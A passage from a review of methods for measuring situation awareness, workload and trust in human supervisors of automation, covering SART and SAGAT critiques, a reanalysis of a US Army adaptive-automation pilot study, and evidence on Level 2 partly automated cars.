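| Car, both | 5.88 | 4.72 | 3.70 | 25.45 | 4.81 |
| Drone, screens | 4.30 | 5.09 | 5.76 | 15.98 | 5.44 |
| Drone, vest | 4.95 | 5.17 | 4.67 | 21.52 | 5.53 |
| Drone, both | 5.09 | 5.50 | 5.26 | 21.52 | 5.79 |

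People reported less awareness and more workload with the drone than with the car. SART scores were about 0.8 standard deviations higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone, which is a large effect. Workload ratings hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough to keep supervisors aware of hazards.

Oddly, people who could see nothing reported more awareness than people watching the scene on three monitors. With the drone, switching from screens to vest raised the SART score by 5.54 points. Lower demand ratings account for 3.27 of those points (three items at 1.09 each), better understanding for 1.95 and supply for 0.32. This breakdown is rough, because neither demand nor understanding on its own differed significantly between vest and screens. But a situation may well seem less complex and variable to someone who cannot see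 it, and SART counts lower demand as greater awareness.

The vest may really have helped, since it told people directly where each threat was. The experiment provided a way to test this, by comparing participants' descriptions of the approaching vehicles with the simulator's record, but the paper does not report how accurate the descriptions were. Wang and colleagues decided against SAGAT because freezing such short trials would have disrupted them, but questions at the end of a trial need no freeze. If the accuracy of the descriptions had risen along with SART scores, the conclusion would be much stronger.

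SART also overlaps with workload measures. In all six conditions, SART demand ratings correlated positively with NASA-TLX ratings (.55 to .90). Wang and colleagues see this as a stable link between awareness and workload, but a simpler explanation is that the two questionnaires, which people filled in one after the other, partly measure the same thing. Wang and colleagues cite a factor analysis of ratings by licensed control room operators, in which SART's demand and supply items belonged to the same factor as the NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort, and only understanding formed a separate factor. They also cite Bolton and colleagues, who object to SART's total for much the same reason as they object to the NASA-TLX total, because SART's three parts are on separate scales.

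According to Green and colleagues, a 2020 meta-analysis by Endsley suggests that SART scores do not predict how well people answer factual questions about the situation. An older study, which Wang and colleagues cite, compared SART directly with a test that has right answers and found that SART was more closely related to operators' confidence and their opinion of their own performance. SART may therefore be useful for measuring how confident operators feel. High confidence combined with poor answers would be a warning sign in people who supervise automation, and researchers can detect it only if they collect both measures.

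### How well awareness predicts performance

People who know what is going on should perform better, so awareness scores should predict performance. Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis found that SAGAT and SPAM scores predicted performance about equally well, with average correlations of .46 and .41. Scores from questions asked at the end of a trial had a higher average correlation, .53.

These averages leave out about half of the evidence because, as Bakdash and colleagues explain, Endsley included only correlations that were significant or nearly so. In small studies, only large correlations are significant. With 24 participants, a correlation below about .27 would not have qualified, so the average had to be higher than that whatever the true correlation was. Her other measure of prediction gave a paper the maximum score if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues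 calculate that if the true correlation is .29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of a significant result with one test, but a 79% chance of at least one with three tests.

They then averaged all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the same papers. The average fell from .46 to .29, and 222 of the 241 correlations were below Endsley's average. The true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −.19 to .66. Even .29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further results without giving figures, often because those results were not significant.

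Endsley justified selecting results on the grounds that "Not all SA is relevant to all performance measures". This is true; for example, knowing which drone has the least battery should not make an operator faster at answering a route alarm. But a low correlation cannot show that a question was irrelevant, because a useless test would also produce low correlations, and discarding them would make it look useful. Researchers could distinguish irrelevant questions from a useless test by specifying which answers should predict which kinds of performance before they collect data.

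A larger analysis, *The validity of situation awareness for performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2022), gave a similar result. It combined 678 correlations from 77 papers and ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was .26, with a plausible range from −.15 to .60, which means that differences in awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. According to Green and colleagues, the same analysis found that SART predicted performance only weakly and that the Mission Awareness Rating Scale, on which soldiers rate themselves at each of Endsley's three levels, did not predict it at all. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 265 results from 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. All sides in this dispute find some relationship between awareness and performance, but they disagree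 about whether it is strong enough for a better awareness score to stand in for better performance.

On present evidence, awareness scores predict performance only weakly, with a correlation of .26. Part of the weakness comes from the tests, because a few right-or-wrong answers per person make a noisy score. If the awareness and performance scores each had a reliability of .6, correcting for it would raise the correlation to .43. Luck and skill also weaken the link, since an operator who understands the situation may still react clumsily, and one who does not may get through an easy shift without trouble. A team choosing between two displays has only the uncorrected scores, so if one display raises SAGAT scores by 10 points, the team still needs to check whether operators using it catch more drifting drones.

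### Paying for awareness with effort

Giving operators more information can improve their decisions while making them work harder. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, had people play a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Participants looked at charts of a proposed trajectory, made an initial decision, saw an AI system's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some groups first saw the positions of satellites, the weather and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere, and some of these groups also answered multiple-choice questions about that information.

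In the first phase, with 90 people, the AI was always right. Before they knew its recommendation, people who saw only the charts agreed with it 60–85% of the time, and those who had the extra information agreed 80–95% of the time. In the second phase, with another 90 people, the AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions that nobody had told them about. Those with the extra information were significantly less likely to accept its mistakes, but they still accepted around 40% of them. They also reported more mental demand and effort on the NASA-TLX.

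Srivastava and colleagues attribute these better decisions to better shared awareness, but they measured awareness mainly by whether the person and the AI agreed. For an AI that is right 60% of the time, they treat 60% agreement as ideal. But someone could reach 60% over ten decisions by accepting all four wrong recommendations and only two of the six right ones, which would mean making the right decision only twice.

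Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure awareness directly in the groups without the extra information. They infer it from performance because, they argue, successful teams share an understanding of their task. Dekker and his co-authors criticised this kind of circular explanation in the folk-model dispute. Srivastava and colleagues could have avoided it by asking everyone afterwards in which weather the AI made mistakes, since the correct answer was known.

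Workload and situation awareness can rise together or move in opposite directions. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) report that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose when people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Harris and colleagues describe air combat simulations in which pilots with little awareness had low workload. Effort spent on understanding the situation improves awareness, while effort spent on something else leaves less attention for the situation. Since a high workload score is compatible with either, it cannot replace a test of awareness.

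### Tests in live operations

SAGAT freezes the task to question the operator, which is impossible with a real aircraft in flight. SPAM does not need a freeze, but its questions still distract people doing dangerous work. To score the answers, researchers also need to know what was true when they asked each question. A simulation computer records this, but on a real battlefield or in a busy city, nobody may know exactly where every vehicle was.

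Green and colleagues work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that also developed the TOAST trust questionnaire, and write for people who run the final realistic trials of military equipment. They report that testers mostly use surveys, which are easy to give after a mission but measure awareness poorly. They suggest adding exercises of less than a day in which a few participants carry out a more controlled mission that testers can pause, or putting the same operators in a simulator. Either would show what operators know during the exercise, but not necessarily what they know in the noise and confusion of the full trial.

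They also propose using messages that soldiers already send. Commanders list the facts they most need, known as essential elements of information, and units report on them. If testers have placed 50 targets in the area, they can calculate how many a sensor operator reported, how many reports were correct and how long they took, without interrupting anyone. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated this method. It probably misses much of what operators expect to happen next, because they mainly report what they have seen.

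Experts can instead watch operators and rate their awareness. Green and colleagues cite some evidence that ratings on one such scale, made for infantry platoon leaders, agree with the results of factual questions and predict performance, but testers would have to rebuild the scale for any other job. Salmon, Stanton and Walker assessed 17 measures for military command and control in *Situation awareness measurement*. They judged none of them adequate alone and recommended combining several kinds.

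### Questions that change the answers

Operators can also learn what to watch from the questions. After a freeze in which researchers ask about batteries, the drone operator is likely to check the batteries more often, so her score at the next freeze may overstate the awareness she would have had without the question. Srivastava and colleagues relied on this effect when they used multiple-choice questions, such as which satellite was closest to Mars, to make participants think about each piece of information. Those questions closely resemble SAGAT questions.

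SAGAT may change what operators pay attention to even if, as Endsley concluded, it does not interfere with performance. Questions about batteries, for example, may draw attention away from the map, improving some kinds of performance and worsening others while the average stays the same. Researchers can reduce this problem by drawing from a large set of questions, so that operators cannot guess what will come next. They can also test for it by comparing how often interrupted and uninterrupted groups notice a problem that none of the questions mention.

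### Knowing the machine as well as the world

All six questions in the drone example are about where the drones are, how much battery they have and where they will go. An operator could answer every one correctly and still not know that drone B's position sensor has become unreliable, or that its software cannot recognise thin cables. People who supervise autonomous systems need to know these things to decide when to step in. If the sensor is wrong, even an operator who reads the display correctly will be mistaken about where the drone is.

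Researchers do not always test this knowledge, even when their experiment depends on it. In the Mars experiment, participants needed to discover that the AI was weak in certain weather. In *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness*, a study of rescue robots, Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) gave operators a display that included a score for noise in the robot's laser sensor, which can make its automatic navigation fail. Operators could take over the robot's controls at any time and also had to solve puzzles that competed for their attention.

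With the new display, which also scored radiation and signs of human activity, the 14 people in the analysis took over faster when the situation changed, reported less workload and gave higher ratings on a trust questionnaire, but they did not find significantly more victims. Ruan and colleagues ran 12 statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and none of the three significant results would remain significant under the strictest correction. The display also sounded a warning whenever a score rose, which alone may explain the faster reactions. Ruan and colleagues treat the trust questionnaire as a measure of operators' trust in their own awareness, but they did not ask operators whether the sensor was noisy or what the robot would do if the sensor became noisier.

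SAGAT can cover such knowledge if the researchers include supervising the machine among the operator's goals when they analyse the task. In the drone example, they could ask the operator at level 1 which drones are flying themselves and which are waiting for instructions, at level 2 whether drone B's position estimate is accurate enough to fly between the pylons, and at level 3 what the drone will do if it loses the radio signal. They can check all three answers against the simulator's record.

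Questions about a machine's limits are harder to score. Researchers can ask an operator how often the drone's software misses a cable in fog, but they can only mark the answer if somebody has measured the rate. If the software learned its task from examples, even its developers may not know where it fails until they have tested it in many conditions.

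## An experiment that measured all three: US Army pilots and adaptive automation

Researchers rarely measure trust, workload and situation awareness in one experiment with several instruments for each. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, by Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory report 2026-02), describes such an experiment with 24 Army pilots. Adaptive automation takes over part of an operator's work when she seems overloaded and hands it back when she seems to have too little to do. The report advises the Army to let pilots decide when to use it and to hide its reasoning from them by default. The averages in the report support letting pilots decide, but they mostly contradict the case for hiding the reasoning.

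### Four tasks at once

The pilots used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a program NASA introduced in 1992 to study workload. It puts four simplified cockpit tasks on one screen, and people do them at the same time. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes the Army's version.

When one of four lights comes on, pilots press a joystick button to turn it off. They listen for their call sign among messages to other aircraft and set a radio to the channel and frequency they hear. They use the joystick to keep a drifting circle over a square in the centre of a grid. They switch pumps on and off to hold two draining fuel tanks near 2,000 units, while some pumps shut off or fail.

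The program scores each task from 0 to 100. If a light stays on for up to five seconds and the score depends only on speed, someone who responds after 1.5 seconds has used 30% of the time and scores 70. People who have never flown can learn all four tasks easily. That makes the battery convenient, but it also means the battery tests the ability to handle several tasks at once more than it tests flying skill.

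### A controller that reads from a script

In a real cockpit, adaptive automation would have to infer the pilot's workload from signals such as heart rhythm or pupil size. Vogl and colleagues consider this infeasible for now, so they used a workload model called IMPRINT, which scores each of 192 possible combinations of subtasks by how much the subtasks interfere with one another. When the score rises above an upper limit, the controller picks the task whose automation would lower it most. When the score drops below a lower limit, the controller picks a task to give back to the pilot.

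The controller therefore has no information about the individual pilot. A calm expert and a struggling beginner doing the same tasks get the same score. The controller also takes the next five seconds of events from the script, which no system in a real aircraft could do. The experiment is about how automation should take over, assuming workload can already be measured.

The automation was set to score 85 on tracking and 80 on each of the other tasks, about as good as a beginner or slightly better. In the 2024 version of the battery, automation set to 80 always puts out the correct light but waits one of the five seconds before doing so, so a score of 80 does not mean being right 80% of the time. For this experiment the team added staged mistakes, such as a burst of static when the automation seemed to choose the wrong radio channel.

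Each pilot did four 10-minute sessions, one for each combination of display (explanatory or opaque) and handoff (voluntary or forced). The explanatory display had a panel showing the workload estimate and the two limits. The opaque display had only an on/off switch for each task. In voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a change and the pilot decided whether to make it. In forced handoffs, the controller made the change and the pilot could not reverse it. The explanatory panel also let pilots adjust, to some extent, how the automation made its decisions, so any difference in results between the displays may come from that control as well as from the explanation.

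### Twenty-seven measures

| | Ratings | Scores and records | Eyes and heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | NASA-TLX; a 1–10 rating every 30 seconds | Four task scores; multitasking efficiency; the model's workload estimate | Pupil size; heart rhythm |
| Awareness | Three parts of SART | SAGAT scores for perception, comprehension and projection | Two measures of how widely the gaze spreads; how often it returns to the tracking and fuel tasks |
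| Trust | Two parts of TOAST, the defence trust questionnaire | Share of time on automation | Looking at each of the four tasks while it was automated |

Pilots answered the SAGAT questions during each session and filled in the NASA-TLX, TOAST and SART afterwards. Before the first session, they answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation, and the team adjusted the trust measures for those answers.

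### What the laboratory concluded

Vogl and colleagues combined the measures of each state into fewer composite scores and tested whether these differed between conditions. They report effect sizes as eta squared. In this design, a value of .35 means that the condition accounts for 35% of the variation left after removing stable differences between pilots.

| | Display | Handoff | Combination of the two |
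|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | .35 | .07 (not significant) | .29 |
| Awareness | .29 | .58 | .24 |
| Trust | .11 (not significant) | .34 | .10 (not significant) |

They had expected explanations to lower workload and raise awareness and trust. They concluded instead that explanatory displays raised workload, that opaque displays gave pilots better comprehension and projection, and that explanation alone did not raise trust. They also concluded that voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension and improved trust calibration. They ranked the opaque display with voluntary handoffs as the best combination for all three states, and the explanatory display with forced handoffs as the worst.

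### Averages that point the other way

An effect size shows how much two conditions differ, but not which one is better, so the table below gives the most important averages. It leaves out the minus signs that the team added to some scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload or more trust.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Explanatory, forced | Explanatory, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
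| NASA-TLX (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lights score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Fuel score | 77.5 | 82.7 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| SAGAT perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| SAGAT comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| SAGAT projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
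| TOAST performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Looking at the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Of the ten workload measures, only multitasking efficiency (effect size .92) and the lights score (.46) differed significantly between displays. Both were better with the explanatory display. If better performance is a sign of lower workload, as the team assumed, that display lowered workload.

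Projection was also better with the explanatory display, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.29 (effect size .62). Comprehension was better with the opaque display, as the team concluded, but by much less (0.78 compared with 0.70). The report's summary says projection was better with opaque displays, but its conclusion describes explanatory displays as supporting projection.

Accidentally swapped column headings would not explain the contradiction. If the opaque and explanatory headings were switched, the multitasking and projection results would match the team's conclusions, but the comprehension result would not, because comprehension would be better with the explanatory display.

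A lost minus sign is a more likely explanation. The team ran a further analysis to find the weighted mix of measures that best separated the two displays. Multitasking efficiency and the lights score had large positive weights, and opaque sessions scored higher on the mix, which the team read as better multitasking and monitoring. But if the reversed scores went into this analysis, the higher score meant that performance was worse in opaque sessions, as the averages show. Only the raw data could confirm this.

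The mix identified the display correctly for 97% of sessions, which shows that pilots behaved differently with the extra panel. Concluding that their workload differed would be reverse inference, like inferring distrust from a brain pattern that has other causes.

### Which measures carried the effects

The team tested each of the 27 measures for an effect of the display, the handoff and the combination of the two, 81 tests in all. Eighteen were significant after correction for the number of tests. Nine were for measures of where pilots looked, six for SAGAT and three for task scores. None were for the seven ratings, pupil size or heart rhythm.

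Workload ratings barely differed between the displays. The average NASA-TLX score was 61.4 with the opaque display and 61.0 with the explanatory one, and the ratings pilots gave every 30 seconds averaged 5.2 and 5.3, respectively. A team using only questionnaires would have concluded that the display did not affect workload.

The physiological measures conflicted. Pupils, which widen with mental effort, were about 9% wider than at rest with the opaque display and 6% wider with the explanatory one. But the heart measure, a ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in heart rhythm that usually rises with workload, was below its resting level in all four conditions. Taken literally, this would mean that pilots had a lower workload while doing four tasks at once than at rest.

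An earlier review from the same laboratory, by Vogl and colleagues, describes how common such disagreement is. Ratings, performance and body signals can each rise, fall or stay level, which gives 27 possible patterns. All three rise or fall together in only two of them. In the pilots' experiment, performance improved with the explanatory display and ratings stayed level, while the changes in body signals went in opposite directions and were not statistically significant.

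The task scores are also an unreliable measure of workload because they appear to include periods when the automation was doing the task. A higher score may mean that the pilot had capacity to spare or that the automation ran for longer. The lights score rose by only 2.3 points, which would be about a tenth of a second if speed alone determined it, but the effect size was large because the difference was consistent. Multitasking efficiency had by far the largest effect, but the report does not explain how the program calculates it. In 2024 the laboratory was still validating a multitasking measure for the battery, apparently the same one.

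The awareness measures also gave different results. SAGAT projection scores more than doubled with the explanatory display, but pilots' SART ratings of their own understanding barely differed, at 4.3 and 4.4 out of 7. The team treated higher demand ratings on SART as a sign of better awareness, although SART's formula subtracts demand. This probably made little difference, because the demand ratings hardly changed.

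### What the awareness questions asked

Among the awareness measures, voluntary handoffs improved comprehension most, with an average score of 0.84 compared with 0.64 for forced handoffs (effect size .63). The report's example of a comprehension question is which tasks were automated at any point in the previous round. A pilot who switched on the automation herself can answer that by remembering what she did, without understanding the situation any better. Knowing which tasks she is responsible for is still useful, but the improvement may not extend to questions about fuel or radio traffic. Perception scores were also lower with voluntary handoffs (0.56 compared with 0.64).

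The example question for projection is how many seconds remain until the next workload rating. Prompts for these ratings came every 30 seconds, so the question tests how well pilots kept track of the experiment's timetable. Projection scores were better with the explanatory display, but a pilot who can predict when the next rating is due will not necessarily notice that a tank is about to run low.

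Vogl and colleagues interpret eye movements in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They treat returning to the fuel task more often as a sign of better awareness, but spending more time looking at it while it is automated as a sign of lower trust. A pilot who checks the automated pumps every few seconds would therefore seem both aware and distrustful. She may be both, but then a design that raises trust as measured by looking time will tend to lower awareness as measured by return frequency. Pilots also returned to the tracking and fuel tasks less often with the explanatory display, but the display gave them something else to look at, so this would be expected whatever their awareness.

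### Whether trust was calibrated

The claim that voluntary handoffs improved trust calibration depends on one significant result out of seven trust measures. While the fuel task was automated, pilots spent 13% of their time looking at it if they had chosen the automation themselves, compared with 26% if they had not (effect size .28, only just significant at p = .049). TOAST scores did not change significantly. Pilots with the explanatory panel did not report understanding the system better, averaging 5.0 compared with 5.1 without it.

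The experiment could not test whether pilots' trust was well calibrated, because the automation performed at the same level in every session. As in Sato and colleagues' gauge-alarm experiments, looking less could mean either well-calibrated trust or complacency. Pilots may also have looked more after forced handoffs simply to find out what the controller had just done.

Time on automation is not much help in measuring pilots' trust. Under forced handoffs, the controller decided when to automate, so the time does not reflect the pilot's trust. The team describes forced handoffs as inflating reliance, but automation was on for an average of about 10% of the time with forced handoffs and 12% with voluntary ones.

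A companion study from the same laboratory, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), did vary the automation's performance. In it, 17 Army aviators used the same battery with automation performance set to 70% in two sessions and 90% in the other two. The pilots could switch the automation on themselves or follow a prompt, so every handoff was voluntary. They used it about equally at both levels, so having the choice did not make their reliance follow the system's performance, at least in five-minute sessions.

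Ranes and colleagues also found that pilots scored about one point higher for every 10% more time they used automation, but did not report less workload. Pilots were more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload higher, so a record of accepted prompts may be a better measure of how busy a pilot is than of how much she trusts the system.

### Whether to hide the reasoning

Vogl and colleagues advise the Army to default to opaque displays and to show explanations only in training, in quiet phases of flight or on demand. But the explanatory display with voluntary handoffs did at least as well as their preferred combination on most of the measures in the table of averages. It had the lowest NASA-TLX rating, the best multitasking and radio scores, and a much better projection score. The opaque display scored better on fuel and slightly better on comprehension.

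Even if the averages had favoured the opaque display, the experiment would be a weak basis for a rule about cockpits. Twenty-four people are too few to detect modest effects or to compare experienced pilots with beginners. Each pilot spent 40 minutes with the automation after a few practice runs, and a new panel probably takes more attention at first than after a month. The automation never got worse or failed in an unfamiliar way, which is when an explanation should be most useful. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge the small sample, the short exposure and the simplicity of the task, and recommend trials in better simulators and real aircraft. But they also make recommendations for flying close to the ground and in poor visibility, conditions that the battery does not simulate.

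The advice also goes against most earlier research. Only two of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found that showing a system's reasoning added workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, the increase was mainly in the NASA-TLX rating of physical demand, which the researchers attributed to extra reading. Twelve of the 17 used participants who were not experts in the task, so the Army's use of working pilots is a strength.

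Later experiments, in which people chose an uncrewed vehicle for a mission with the help of automated advice, have also mostly found that explanation helps. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who saw more of the reasoning behind the advice judged it more accurately, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues also found that more information led to faster decisions, less workload and more trust, but it improved the decisions themselves only when the system also recommended an option.

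*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) reports that several researchers do expect a trade-off, in which showing more of a system's reasoning raises both trust and workload. This is plausible for a pilot with four tasks already on her screen, and the effect may depend on what the system explains. In the vehicle experiments, the extra information helped people judge whether a recommendation was right. The Army's panel showed the controller's reason for taking over a task, but not how well it would do the task. A pilot deciding whether to trust the automation with the radio would learn little from a graph of her own estimated workload.

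Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on demand with the vehicle task in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. People chose the more detailed display on 41% of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult. They used the automation no more accurately than when the display was fixed at either level of detail. More detail made decisions faster in that study but not more accurate, although the team's pooled analysis of its experiments still favours more detail for accuracy, workload and trust. For the Army, a more informative test would have the automation start to fail partway through a session, with and without a panel showing how well it is performing, and record how long pilots take to notice the failure.

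## Partly automated cars

The automation in the Army experiment never failed in an unfamiliar way, but drivers of partly automated cars face that risk on public roads. The engineering standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, the car steers and controls its speed. The driver does everything else, including watching the road, spotting hazards, noticing when the automation cannot handle a situation and taking over immediately. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must still be ready to take over.

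A Level 2 car does not always warn the driver that it needs help. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the cruise control in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E does not slow down above 65 mph for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. A driver approaching a broken-down car at 70 mph may therefore get no request to take over.

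Watching for such rare events is hard, as the UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) explains. In one simulator study it reviews, people using Level 2 automation got worse during the drive at telling dangerously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones. They also raised more false alarms over time, while people driving manually raised fewer. Having too little to do probably explains part of this. Drivers can also lose track of whether the automation is on, since bumping the cruise control stalk or turning the wheel slightly may switch it off. In an Australian road study, several drivers believed the car was still steering after it had returned to manual control.

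### What each measure can show

Takeover time is how long a driver needs to regain control after a warning or a failure. Takeover quality is how well the driver then handles the car, judged for example by whether it leaves its lane or hits something. Researchers need both measures because a slower takeover can be better. Suppose two drivers get a warning to take over before a lane closure. One grabs the wheel after 1.2 seconds and swerves into the next lane without looking. The other takes 2.5 seconds, checks the mirror and merges smoothly.

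A long takeover time can have more than one cause. In a simulator study of lane changes, drivers took longer to switch on the indicator after using Level 2 automation than after driving manually. The researchers thought the drivers needed the extra time to check the car's status and the surrounding traffic, which suggests that they had lost some awareness but sensibly restored it before acting. In another simulator study, people who drove with their hands off the wheel responded later and strayed further into other lanes, which is easier to interpret.

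Drivers rarely have to take over in an emergency, so researchers also look for signs that they are ready to. One road study recorded the feet of 30 drivers who had used adaptive cruise control before. The drivers kept their feet on or above the accelerator about 66% of the time while the system was on, and less often as the drive went on. They may have been relying on the system more, or just getting comfortable.

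Eye tracking shows where drivers look and for how long. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. A car at 70 mph travels 63 metres in two seconds. But drivers can face the road without attending to it. In the second crash that the NTSB investigated, in Philadelphia, the driver had probably been using her phone. The NTSB found that Ford's camera system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

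Many cars check for hands on the wheel with a sensor that detects turning force. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, a message appears if the sensor detects no turning force for 15 seconds. The sensor cannot show whether the driver is paying attention, and the Department for Transport cites evidence that such sensors have had limited success monitoring engagement. But hand position seems to affect how drivers see their role. In a French simulator study, people felt responsible for the car with their hands on the wheel and more like passengers with them off.

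Camera-based driver monitoring combines eye tracking with a rule for when to warn the driver. Ford's system counts the driver as attentive only when they look at the windscreen, and it issues an alert after five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere. However, a forward look of 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time. The system also cannot detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

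Questionnaires, unlike cameras, can measure what drivers expect of the car. In a Dutch survey of 1,137 Level 2 users, 89% trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, and 70% trusted it to stay centred in its lane. These answers show whether trust is well calibrated only if researchers compare them with what the car can do. In a survey of 369 Canadian drivers, people who thought they understood their system trusted it more, but people who scored better on a knowledge test did not. In another survey, of more than 700 people, only 9% knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. Knowledge tests like these have right answers, as SAGAT questions do, and cost no more than trust questionnaires.

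### The UK evidence review

The Department for Transport commissioned the National Centre for Social Research to find out what was known about Level 2 driving before the UK regulated more advanced systems. The researchers searched for academic papers based on data from 2017 onwards and found 6,210. A large language model helped them exclude 1,003, and a researcher checked a selection of its decisions. They screened the rest by title and abstract, read 250 in full and judged 102 eligible. From these they chose 59 by relevance and quality, preferring studies on real roads to simulations. Thirty used real vehicles, 21 used simulators and eight were surveys. Only one of the 59 came from the UK.

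Most drivers trusted Level 2 systems, and trust usually grew with use. Drivers who trusted the system too much felt less responsible, watched the road less and were more likely to miss its errors. It is less clear whether experience helps drivers match their trust to what the system can do. In one road study, people trusted the car less to handle rain, night driving or a deer in the road after a drive, although they had not met all of these situations. They seem to have learned something general about its limits. In a Chinese survey about Autopilot, however, people who had used it for longer trusted it more, and the researchers suspected that they trusted it more than its abilities justified.

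Misuse included texting, using the system in fog or on residential streets, and taking hands off the wheel when the system required them on. One per cent of the Dutch users admitted sleeping at least occasionally while the system was on. A study of everyday driving found misuse in nearly 60% of safety-critical events. To tell how much misuse raises the risk, researchers also need to know how common it is when nothing goes wrong.

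Most of the evidence suggests that drivers pay less attention with Level 2 automation on. They looked away from the road more, checked their mirrors less and anticipated fewer hazards. In one simulator study, they spent more time looking at billboards and recognised more of them afterwards. Tesla owners using Autopilot kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how long each glance away lasted. The other 11% of an hour is 396 seconds, which could be 396 one-second glances or about 79 five-second ones, and the longer glances would be far more dangerous.

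Studies in the review disagree about how Level 2 automation affects drivers' workload. Compared with manual driving, three found higher workload, four found lower workload and seven found little or no difference. One study is in two of these groups because its drivers rated their workload as the same or lower, but objective measures indicated that it had risen. Three of the four studies that found lower workload relied on drivers' ratings, while most of those that found little or no difference used measures such as heart rate or reaction time. Drivers may feel relieved of work while supervising the automation still takes mental effort.

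Some studies may have found no difference because their samples were small. If 16 people each drive both manually and with automation, the study has only about a 46% chance of detecting a real difference of half a standard deviation. The review acknowledges that the studies did not report whether their samples were large enough.

Four road studies found that drivers using partial automation were as engaged in the task as when driving manually, while two other studies found them less engaged. Drivers in the four road studies had never used the automation before, and some of the researchers measured engagement with EEG. The other two studies relied on questionnaires, and their participants had more varied experience. New users may stay engaged because the system is novel, and real traffic may keep any driver alert. The studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

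### Simulators and months on the road

In a simulator, researchers can make the automation fail at the same moment for every driver without endangering anybody. Japanese researchers used this to compare malfunctions with failures in conditions the car was not built for. Drivers' trust fell in both cases, but it fell more after malfunctions. Telling drivers about the system's limits beforehand reduced the loss of trust caused by unsuitable conditions, but not the loss caused by malfunctions.

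Most simulator sessions are short, and many participants have little or no experience with automation, so they may not behave like someone who has owned a partly automated car for a year. In a 20-month study of everyday driving, drivers experienced with Level 2 automation were nearly twice as likely to do something else, such as use a phone, when the system was on as when they drove manually. Drivers new to it tended to do so less when the system was on. A one-hour test with beginners could therefore suggest that automation makes drivers more careful.

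Trust changes over a similar period. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 15 people new to adaptive cruise control drove the same route with it ten times over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Researchers who had stopped after one drive would have underestimated how much these drivers came to trust the system. Drivers tended to forget limitations they had read about in the manual but not met on the road, so stable trust was not necessarily well calibrated.

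Six weeks of practice with a Level 2 car reduced drivers' workload on a straight motorway, but workload stayed high on a winding mountain road. One road study found no difference in sleepiness between manual and automated driving, but its 16 participants drove for only 40 minutes, in ten-minute stretches. Studies with longer drives and more participants found that automation made drivers drowsier. On a Swedish motorway, this happened mainly at night, when drivers were already tired.

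Data from everyday driving are not necessarily better evidence about cause and effect, because owners choose when to switch the system on. If they use it mostly on quiet motorways, where they would be more tempted to use a phone even when driving manually, some of the difference in the 20-month study comes from the road. Serious failures are also rare, so researchers may wait months to see a single emergency takeover. Only five of the 59 studies in the UK review followed people's everyday driving over long periods. Simulators are better for studying how drivers respond to a particular failure, while everyday data are better for estimating how attentive drivers are likely to be when one occurs.

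### What investigators inferred from a crash

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The NTSB reconstructed the Ford driver's last half-minute before the crash mainly from the car's computers and data the car had sent to Ford.

| Time before impact | What the car recorded |
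|---|---|
| 29 seconds | A visual and sound alert to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | The same alert again |
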